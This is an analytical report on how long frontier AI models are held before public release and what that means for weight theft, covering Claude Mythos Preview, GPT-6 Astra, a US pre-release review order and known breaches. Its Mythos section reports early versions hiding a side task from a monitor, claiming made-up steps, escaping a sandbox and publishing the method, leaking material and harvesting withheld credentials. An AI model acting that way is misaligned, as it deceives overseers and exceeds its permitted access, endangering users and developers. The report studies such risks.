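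Investors add to the pressure to release models quickly. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) argued that holding a model back is expensive for companies that must raise another $20 billion every year, because investors want to see revenue grow.

Anthropic's handling of its first Claude, which it deployed only once its lead had narrowed, fits this explanation too.

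Competition made companies want to move faster, and they also became better at preparing a model for sale. By the time of o1 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI could reuse much of the safety training it had developed for GPT-4. For GPT-4.5, it also reused two sets of difficult test questions from its work on recent systems, and prioritised these over having people attack the new model directly. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers only 51 per cent of the time on one set, so the old questions were still hard enough to be informative.

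Some of the shortening would probably have happened without rivals. The public evidence does not show precisely how much was due to competition and how much to better methods. Testers describe having too little time, which suggests that companies cut further than better methods alone would have allowed. In July 2026, some testers were still telling Axios that they had days where they used to have weeks.

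### The mathematics olympiad model

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It said that GPT-5 would come out soon, but that it did not expect to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

Field and colleagues describe the olympiad model as a version of GPT-5, but OpenAI presented it as a separate research model. The distinction affects the length of the window. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than three weeks after the announcement, but planned to wait months before releasing the olympiad model. That wait is counted from the announcement, not from the end of training, for which OpenAI gave no date.

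An experimental model can be worth stealing for the one thing it does better than any public model, even if it is slow, expensive to run or poor at everyday tasks, and even if its developer never sells it in that form. In this case OpenAI had publicly disclosed the model's existence and capabilities, which gave up any protection secrecy might have provided.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had one model that reached testers four weeks before release and another, better at mathematics, that had no release date. A timeline based only on released products would omit models like the second.

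### What people expected next

Anders and Buck, an AI safety researcher at Redwood, tried to estimate how far ahead company employees are. They compared two ways for Buck to learn more: a job at a leading AI company, or a crystal ball showing everything Buck would otherwise know some months later. They judged the two equally useful for making AI development go well if the crystal ball reached about 2.5 months ahead. The company staff they asked gave a similar median answer.

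This figure covers everything an employee might learn, including how companies train models to behave safely, which Buck and Anders consider the most important part, so it is not an estimate of the exposure window. They think staff usually learn about new abilities only slightly before outsiders do. The number is also smaller than it would be for most people, because Buck already hears a good deal from friends in the industry and a new employee would learn the secrets of only one company. Still, the estimate suggests that insiders did not routinely have models half a year ahead of the public's at the time.

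Buck and Anders expected competition to shrink this lead further in the short term, but they also described how it could grow again. If a company's own models speed up its research, the company may pull clearly ahead of its rivals and have less need to release anything. It could keep its best model for research and sell a weaker one. A two-month delay would also matter more, because research would advance further in that time. In a possible sign of change, Anthropic was already using Claude Mythos Preview internally and did not plan a general release, although it published test results after about a month.

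They mention regulation and employee pressure as forces in the other direction. A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. Such reports could make a long internal deployment less secret without making it shorter.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 were more inclined to expect secrecy. Asked about future models able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI research, 20 gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government, or expected something in between. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of all 25 interviewees predicted more broadly that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research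 abilities for their own use.

These percentages are weak as a forecast, and the interviewees' reasons are more informative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, many of whom they found through publications on AI that improves itself or through other interviewees. They used an AI model to sort the answers into categories.

Twelve of them raised competitive advantage, because selling a model that can do AI research helps rivals catch up. Ten pointed to the shortage of chips, since a chip that is serving customers cannot also run the company's own experiments. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, a company would get less value from selling that computing to the public for under $1 million than from using it for research.

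Ten interviewees mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release, and seven thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. The disagreement is largely about whether a company gains more from using its best model privately for a month or from selling it for a month. Until 2025, selling was usually worth more, because models could not do enough research to outweigh the revenue. A company that needs money every year may still have to sell something, even when private use is worth more in the long run.

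One PhD student described a way to do both. A company could build a large model, never release it, and use it to train smaller, cheaper models for customers. Each smaller model might then reach the public within weeks of being trained.

Six interviewees gave security as a reason to keep models internal, for example to stop rivals from distilling them. Keeping a model internal would work against distillation, but it would not protect the weights from an intruder trying to steal a model that was not for sale.

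## February to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and release to chosen organisations

In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was too good at breaking into software. The company gave access to chosen organisations instead, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Its own documents date most of the steps:

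| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Mythos Preview goes into internal use | 24 February | 0 |
| First outside partners get access | probably March | not published |
| Anthropic announces the model | 7 April | 42 |
| Anthropic reports first results | 22 May | 87 |
| Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations | 2 June | 98 |
| Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, comes out | 9 June | 105 |

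### The 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. Early results for Mythos Preview suggested that the model was so capable that the company worried about what it might do inside internal systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small group of testers and kept it out of tools in which the model acts on its own, such as the programming agent Claude Code.

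Anthropic describes about a dozen quick assessments that staff ran in parallel. In one, they gave the model a week of real requests employees had made to coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important encryption keys. It refused, even under pressure. The reviewers found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals, but they found that it was better than its predecessor at hiding a side task from a monitor and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Research leaders then approved wider internal use.

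The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version put internal technical material on a public code-sharing site against the user's wishes. Others searched computer memory for login credentials and obtained some that Anthropic had withheld.

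Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. The review had not tested the model enough in long working sessions, which were the company's main concern, and the 24-hour limit had led the team to focus on finding blatant failures.

These incidents show that internal use can leak secrets without any intruder, though they did not expose the weights. The computer in the escape test was separate from the system that held the weights, and the model showed no ability to reach that system.

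### Why Anthropic held the model back

To attack software, an attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Earlier models were poor at building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in part of the Firefox web browser, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In a test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

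The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked each report. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

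Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training in writing exploits, so other developers could expect to see it in their own models.

Anthropic's researchers were most worried that Mythos Preview could combine several exploits into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at building exploits one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

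The same ability made the weights unusually attractive to steal. In April, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. A thief with the weights could have used the model to search the same programs, and would probably have found some of the same flaws before they were patched.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes security measures that included limits on how fast data could leave sensitive networks and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. The company designed these measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not the most capable states or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights.

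### Who had access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April. A draft blog post about it had leaked earlier, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

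Anthropic restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. That would bring the total to about 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

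Limited release is a stage between internal deployment and general release. It partly ended Anthropic's exclusive access to the model's abilities, since about 50 organisations could now use them, including Google, a direct competitor. No one else could, so the exclusivity premium remained high. The premium probably fell a little with each repaired flaw, because a stolen copy is less useful for attacking software whose makers have already used the model to fix it.

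More parties could use the model, but they did not need copies of the weights because they reached it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The main new risk was therefore that an intruder would use a partner's access, and at least one intrusion came through a vendor. The risk to the weights probably rose less, although offering the model on three outside platforms may have put copies on more machines.

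### What the defenders did with the time

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

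Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Repairs there went much more slowly:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious by those checks | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

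Maintainers had repaired about 14 per cent of the serious flaws they knew about. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic believes it missed some repairs that maintainers did not announce. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

The head start therefore helped organisations that had their own security staff more than it helped volunteer projects. Finding flaws was no longer the slowest step, so more weeks of exclusive access would have produced more reports, but not necessarily many more repairs.

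### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards for a public version. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two models share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, as do their 5.1 successors.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, and pass any they find to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

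A week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. The company is unlikely to have solved the problem in seven days. The June statement called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic gave up some of the precision. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and the company said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

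### Why 42 and 105 days are not the exact window

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it and 105 days before the public could use a model of its class, though neither period is the exposure window.

Training continued after 24 February. Anthropic changed how it trained the model several times in response to the incidents during internal use, and it gives no date for the final version. The announcement came less than 42 days after the last change to the weights, but more than 42 days after the end of pretraining, which must have come before 24 February.

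The end date is also a problem, because Mythos Preview itself did not reach the public on 9 June. Anthropic (2026) calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations of a new large language model", and Anthropic charges less than half as much for them as for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* instead describes the launch as a public version of the model that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic has not published when it finished training the new model, so Fable 5 may have been released only a few weeks after its training ended.

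The 105 days measure how long Anthropic had abilities of this level before it sold them to the public. This is arguably more useful than the strict window for judging the risk of theft, because a thief wants the abilities, whichever version has them. Early versions seem to have had most of these abilities. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint without safeguards for its biology tests with human experts, and it judged that checkpoint's dangerous abilities comparable to those of the released model.

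The gap was three and a half months, about half of GPT-4's seven. GPT-4's gap is counted from the end of pretraining, and Mythos Preview's would be longer if counted the same way. Even without that adjustment, it was longer than the one to three months that had become typical.

The public release of Fable 5 on 9 June was also only partial, because the model's safeguards block the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic soon suspended access to Fable 5 because of a US government directive.

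### The February risk report

A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into internal use. The policy requires regular public reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, says the company considered all its models, "including those we run only internally", but names Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. METR reviewed part of the report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they do not apply to Mythos Preview.

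The policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company then has 30 days to publish a discussion of the change in risk. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. However, the policy sets no deadline for the determination, so the 30 days may have started after internal use began, or never started.

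*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, an online essay, examines whether the company broke its rules and considers the internal-use case unclear. Anthropic rated the risk from the model acting against its wishes as "very low, but higher than for previous models", but did not state whether the increase was significant.

The author considers the complaint about outside partners stronger. The policy also requires a discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic seems to have treated the April release to chosen organisations as such a deployment, but some partners had already been using the model for weeks. One commenter objected that "public" naturally means open to the general public, in which case this duty had not arisen even in April. The policy does not define the term.

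The wording leaves Anthropic so much discretion that a clear breach is hard to establish. The February report was still misleading about what models the company had. Anthropic may have finished writing it before the 24-hour review ended, and Opus 4.6 was surely still the model its staff used most. But the company had ordered that review because it already expected Mythos Preview to be very capable. A sentence about a stronger model in testing would have corrected that, but it would also have alerted potential thieves to a new model they could steal.

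### Was the model dangerous enough to hold back?

The case for delay is that attackers could have the advantage until software makers have fixed existing flaws. In the long run, Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they release their software. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes, which some people feared would help attackers but which are now a standard defensive tool. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

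Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supported the decision. His *Claude Mythos* contrasts it with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2, which rested on a general fear of the unknown. He thinks that selling Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software. He admits to taking Anthropic's word for much of this, but argues that large technology companies would not have joined the project if the claims were false.

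In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that almost nobody had repaired the flaws, and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

Anthropic worried mainly about the model's ability to exploit flaws, so his point about finding them does not settle the matter. The evidence for a large advance in exploiting flaws is fairly strong. Anthropic made the Firefox comparison itself, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

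Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of the findings. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some findings, so that people can later verify that it had them at the time. It also paid outside experts to check a sample of 198 reports, and they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

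*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, raises a different objection. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. It also argues that giving access to only a few chosen partners loses most of the benefits of a public release.

Anthropic might accept the first part of this, since it also judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It withheld the model to prevent serious but smaller harm, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids. The disagreement is largely about whether harm on that scale justifies keeping a model from the public for months.

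The repair figures weaken the argument for delay somewhat. If the purpose was to fix the world's software first, Anthropic released Fable 5 far too early, because the maintainers of open-source code had probably not yet heard about most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had flagged in it. New safeguards made the release possible, and the company could have started building them whether or not it gave anyone early access.

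## June to December 2026: governments review models before release

Anthropic decided by itself to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, but in June 2026 the US government became involved in model releases too. It began setting up a voluntary review of the most capable new models, and an export-control directive took one already public model off the market for almost three weeks.

### The executive order of 2 June

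President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their models before release.

The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the order defines by their ability to attack computer systems. The order names no model, company or amount of computing power. Officials had to develop a classified set of tests and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether each model is covered.

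Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. The definition is also narrow enough to exclude a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into software.

A developer can ask for a decision on whether a model is covered while it is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The partners' early access resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps pick the participants.

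Trump had called off signing an earlier draft in May. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The cybersecurity news site The Record wrote that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days, so the final figure is much closer to what they wanted.

All of this is formally voluntary, and the order rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence or any other approval. Companies will probably not feel free to refuse, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

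The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. The order doesn't define "appropriate", and according to the commentary on Mondaq, officials still had to work out the safeguards for model weights.

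These requirements apply only to the government. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American technology from theft, but the order does not call for developers to improve security for the weights on their own servers while they wait for the review.

It is also unclear whether the government receives the weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the review as giving the federal government a copy of an unreleased model, but the order refers only to "access", which a developer could provide through an online interface without handing over any files. A government copy would increase the risk of theft, because the weights could then be stolen from either the government or the developer.

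### When the 30 days end

News reports differed on when the 30 days end. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the government would get models up to 30 days before their broader release. Its account suggests that the review adds at most a month to the public's wait.

Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when limited release begins, and general release comes later. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner.

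Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September and the review takes the full 30 days. Trusted partners get the model on 1 October. The date of general release then depends on how long the partners have it to themselves:

| Length of the partners' stage | General release | Wait since the review began |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 October | 30 days |
| Two weeks, as with GPT-5.6 | 15 October | 44 days |
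| 63 days, as between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 | 3 December | 93 days |

The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, so the total has no upper limit either.

The draft's 90 days and the final order's 30 probably run to the same end point. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences, the number of days and an added role for the Secretary of Commerce. However, Gizmodo describes the draft's 90 days as running up to a model's "wider release". If that meant general release, the two figures would measure different things, and the cut might be slightly smaller than it looks.

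Thirty days is also a maximum, and a review need not delay release if it takes place while the developer is still doing its own tests. But the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30 days.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The two most important cases of the summer began before the framework existed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June under a US export-control directive, and restored it 19 days later, on 1 July.

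The June order did not change export controls, which are compulsory restrictions on supplying sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Its ban on compulsory licensing limits only how officials may interpret the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A developer could therefore follow a voluntary process and still face a binding instruction from another part of the government.

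Fable 5 came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used a model of this class. Because of the withdrawal, lasting public access did not begin until day 127. The time to general release is 105 days, since any customer could use Fable 5 on 9 June, but 127 days is a better measure of how long abilities of this level were hard to get.

The withdrawal restored part of the exclusivity premium, because from 12 June a stolen copy again gave a thief something the public could not buy. The premium probably did not return to its old level, since customers had already learned what the model could do and rivals could have collected some of its answers. The weights stayed on Anthropic's systems, so the withdrawal did not make them harder to steal.

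OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 approved organisations on 26 June, and to everyone about two weeks later. This limited release was shorter than that of Mythos Preview and included fewer organisations.

Two weeks of limited release is weak evidence about the whole period between training and public release, but it shows that a developer could quickly extend access from selected organisations to the public when it wanted to.

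### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework at the beginning of August, roughly on schedule. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House and AI company staff went through the document the next day. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the government did not plan to publish the document.

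The White House had still not published its testing framework by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Adam Conner discussed it for the legal site Lawfare. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who described the August meetings to reporters. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's tests of cyber ability.

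The framework excludes open models, which makes some sense as far as theft is concerned. But an open model with dangerous abilities spreads further than a stolen one, and its release can't be reversed. The exclusion would be harder to defend if an open model reached the frontier.

The same sources gave more detail about security than the order does. During the 30 days, reviewers would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and employees' access would be limited. Axios does not specify whose employees. It probably means government reviewers, but if the limit applied to the developer's staff, it would also restrict internal deployment. The reference to storing models suggests that the government may hold copies of the weights, although a "model" in a secure environment could also be a connection to the developer's servers.

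Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions. This should make the results more reliable than those of the early GPT-4 tests, which did not all cover the final version. But reviewing a nearly finished model is more likely to delay its release than reviewing an early checkpoint, which could be done while training continued.

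Outsiders cannot tell whether the typical review takes three days or thirty, because officials do not publish how many models they have reviewed or for how many days. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves classified. Developers could otherwise train models to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn what worries the NSA. It is harder to see what harm would come from publishing the number and length of reviews.

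In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement covers independent audits and internal controls, and is not binding. On 3 December the parties set the first deadlines, including the end of that month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines apply to companies' controls and auditors, so they do not directly delay any model's release, although an auditor who found a serious problem could cause a delay.

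### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published more about the weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release than it had for most earlier models. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety rules. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since 6 August |
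|---|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that Astra may be Critical | 6 August | 0 |
| OpenAI announces this and tightens security | 7 August | 1 |
| OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions | 28 August | 22 |
| OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical | 1 September | 26 |
| Limited release begins | 3 September | 28 |
| Business and Pro customers start to get access | 4 September | 29 |

A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

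OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

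A version worth stealing therefore existed by 6 August. At least 29 days passed between the first alarming results and the model's release to ordinary paying customers.

OpenAI states that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks" to strengthen its safeguards. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after AI agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is clearer evidence of a safety delay than exists for GPT-4. But as with GPT-4, OpenAI does not give the release date it originally planned, so the net delay is unknown.

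OpenAI used some of the time before release to protect the model. In August it announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights, more monitoring, restricted network access and isolated test environments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. These steps reduced the number of ways to reach the model, but the wait also grew longer. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the measures worked, so it is unclear whether the overall risk of theft rose or fell.

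The government's review was probably not the main reason for the delay. In its September post, OpenAI attributes the delay to its own safeguards. Its internal rules already required protections for a Critical model, including during internal use, so it would have had work to do even without government involvement. The timing would still fit a government review of up to 30 days, since OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing Astra and limited release came 27 days later.

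The limited stage was very short. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 3 September that only businesses would get the model at first. A day later, it began to reach Business customers and anyone on a Pro plan at $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Other paying users were due to get it within a week of the launch (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The general release date could therefore be 4 September or up to six days later, depending on whether access through an expensive subscription counts as general release.

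At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with safeguards against such use. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

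### A window that splits by ability

The period of limited release before a model's public release became shorter during 2026. It lasted 63 days for abilities at Mythos Preview's level, about two weeks for GPT-5.6, and one day for Astra. The three cases are not fully comparable, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale and Astra had a long delay before its limited release began.

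The later releases do not all fit the downward trend either. In October Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. By November Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and also had a new Claude Mythos 5.2. It had earlier used the Fable name for a public version and the Mythos name for a version limited to vetted users. These facts do not show how long the companies had held the models.

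There is no good evidence that the whole window between training and release has grown since the spring for general abilities such as programming and writing. Claude Fable 5.1 has a June knowledge cutoff, so its weights last changed at most three months before release. Astra's window was at least 29 days, and could be much longer because of the pause in its training. Both are consistent with the one to three months that seemed typical at the start of the year.

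The pace of OpenAI's releases also suggests that neither the new reviews nor the stronger safeguards had caused a large slowdown by September. GPT-5.6 reached its first outside organisations 64 days after the release of GPT-5.5, and Astra followed 69 days after that. Frequent releases don't rule out long windows, though. Competition was still strong, with Anthropic and OpenAI launching their new models two days apart.

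For hacking abilities, the window has become much longer and often has no planned end. As with Fable and Mythos 5.1, some of Astra's abilities remained reserved for vetted users after the model's public release. The length of the window now varies more between kinds of ability within a model than between models.

If the government regularly uses its full 30 days and asks for models that are almost finished, the wait before limited release should grow for every covered model, including for its harmless abilities. Better safeguards would tend to shorten the wait, because a developer that trusts them has less reason to hold back the whole model.

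### Rules in Europe, California and New York

Other rules affect the waiting period less directly. Developers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Does it lengthen the wait? | Does it require protection of the weights? |
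|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Possibly, by up to 30 days before limited release | For the government's access only |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, by up to about four weeks | Yes, for developers that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | Not directly | Large developers must publish and follow their own security practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not directly | Much as in California |

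Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or about four calendar weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Outside testers have often had far less time, so a developer that followed the guidance closely might have to start testing earlier or release later. Starting earlier would not lengthen the time between training and release. The European evaluations and the American review would take about a month if they ran at the same time, or about 58 days if one followed the other.

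The code also addresses theft more explicitly than the other rules do. Developers that sign it commit to protecting their models against threats including outside criminals and insiders until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment therefore covers the whole period before release and continues afterwards. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

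SB 53 covers the period before release mainly by requiring reports. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require them to wait for a reply before they use or release a model.

A three-month reporting cycle is long compared with the typical window between training and release. If a company starts using a model internally just after one report and releases it ten weeks later, officials may not learn of the internal use until after the release. The reports are better suited to models that companies keep internal for a long time, such as those used only for their own research. New York's law follows California's closely, so it will probably have the same weakness, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

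California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders, and to follow what they publish. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company with modest security could comply by describing it accurately. However, it can no longer legally promise strong protection and provide less.

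## Known breaches involving models before general release

No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model before its release. Outsiders have distributed the weights of two models that the developers had shared only with selected users. In the other known cases, outsiders were able to use a model, obtained information, or got nothing.

| Incident | What outsiders got | Through whom | When |
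|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, early 2023 | Information | An outside intruder | Possibly before GPT-4's release |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Probably an approved recipient | One week into limited release |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Weights | An early-access customer's employee | During limited release |
| xAI key, July 2025 | Possible use | A US government employee | Unclear |
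| Mythos drafts, March 2026 | Information | Anthropic's own mistake | 12 days before the announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use | A contractor's employee | Day of the announcement |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies, by August 2026 | Not the unreleased model they wanted | AI vendors | Before release |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Information | Third-party software | No link to a particular model |
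| Arrest at OpenAI, October 2026 | Possibly information | An employee, allegedly | No link to a particular model |

### Weights: LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the files to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it kept the process in place. Within days, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

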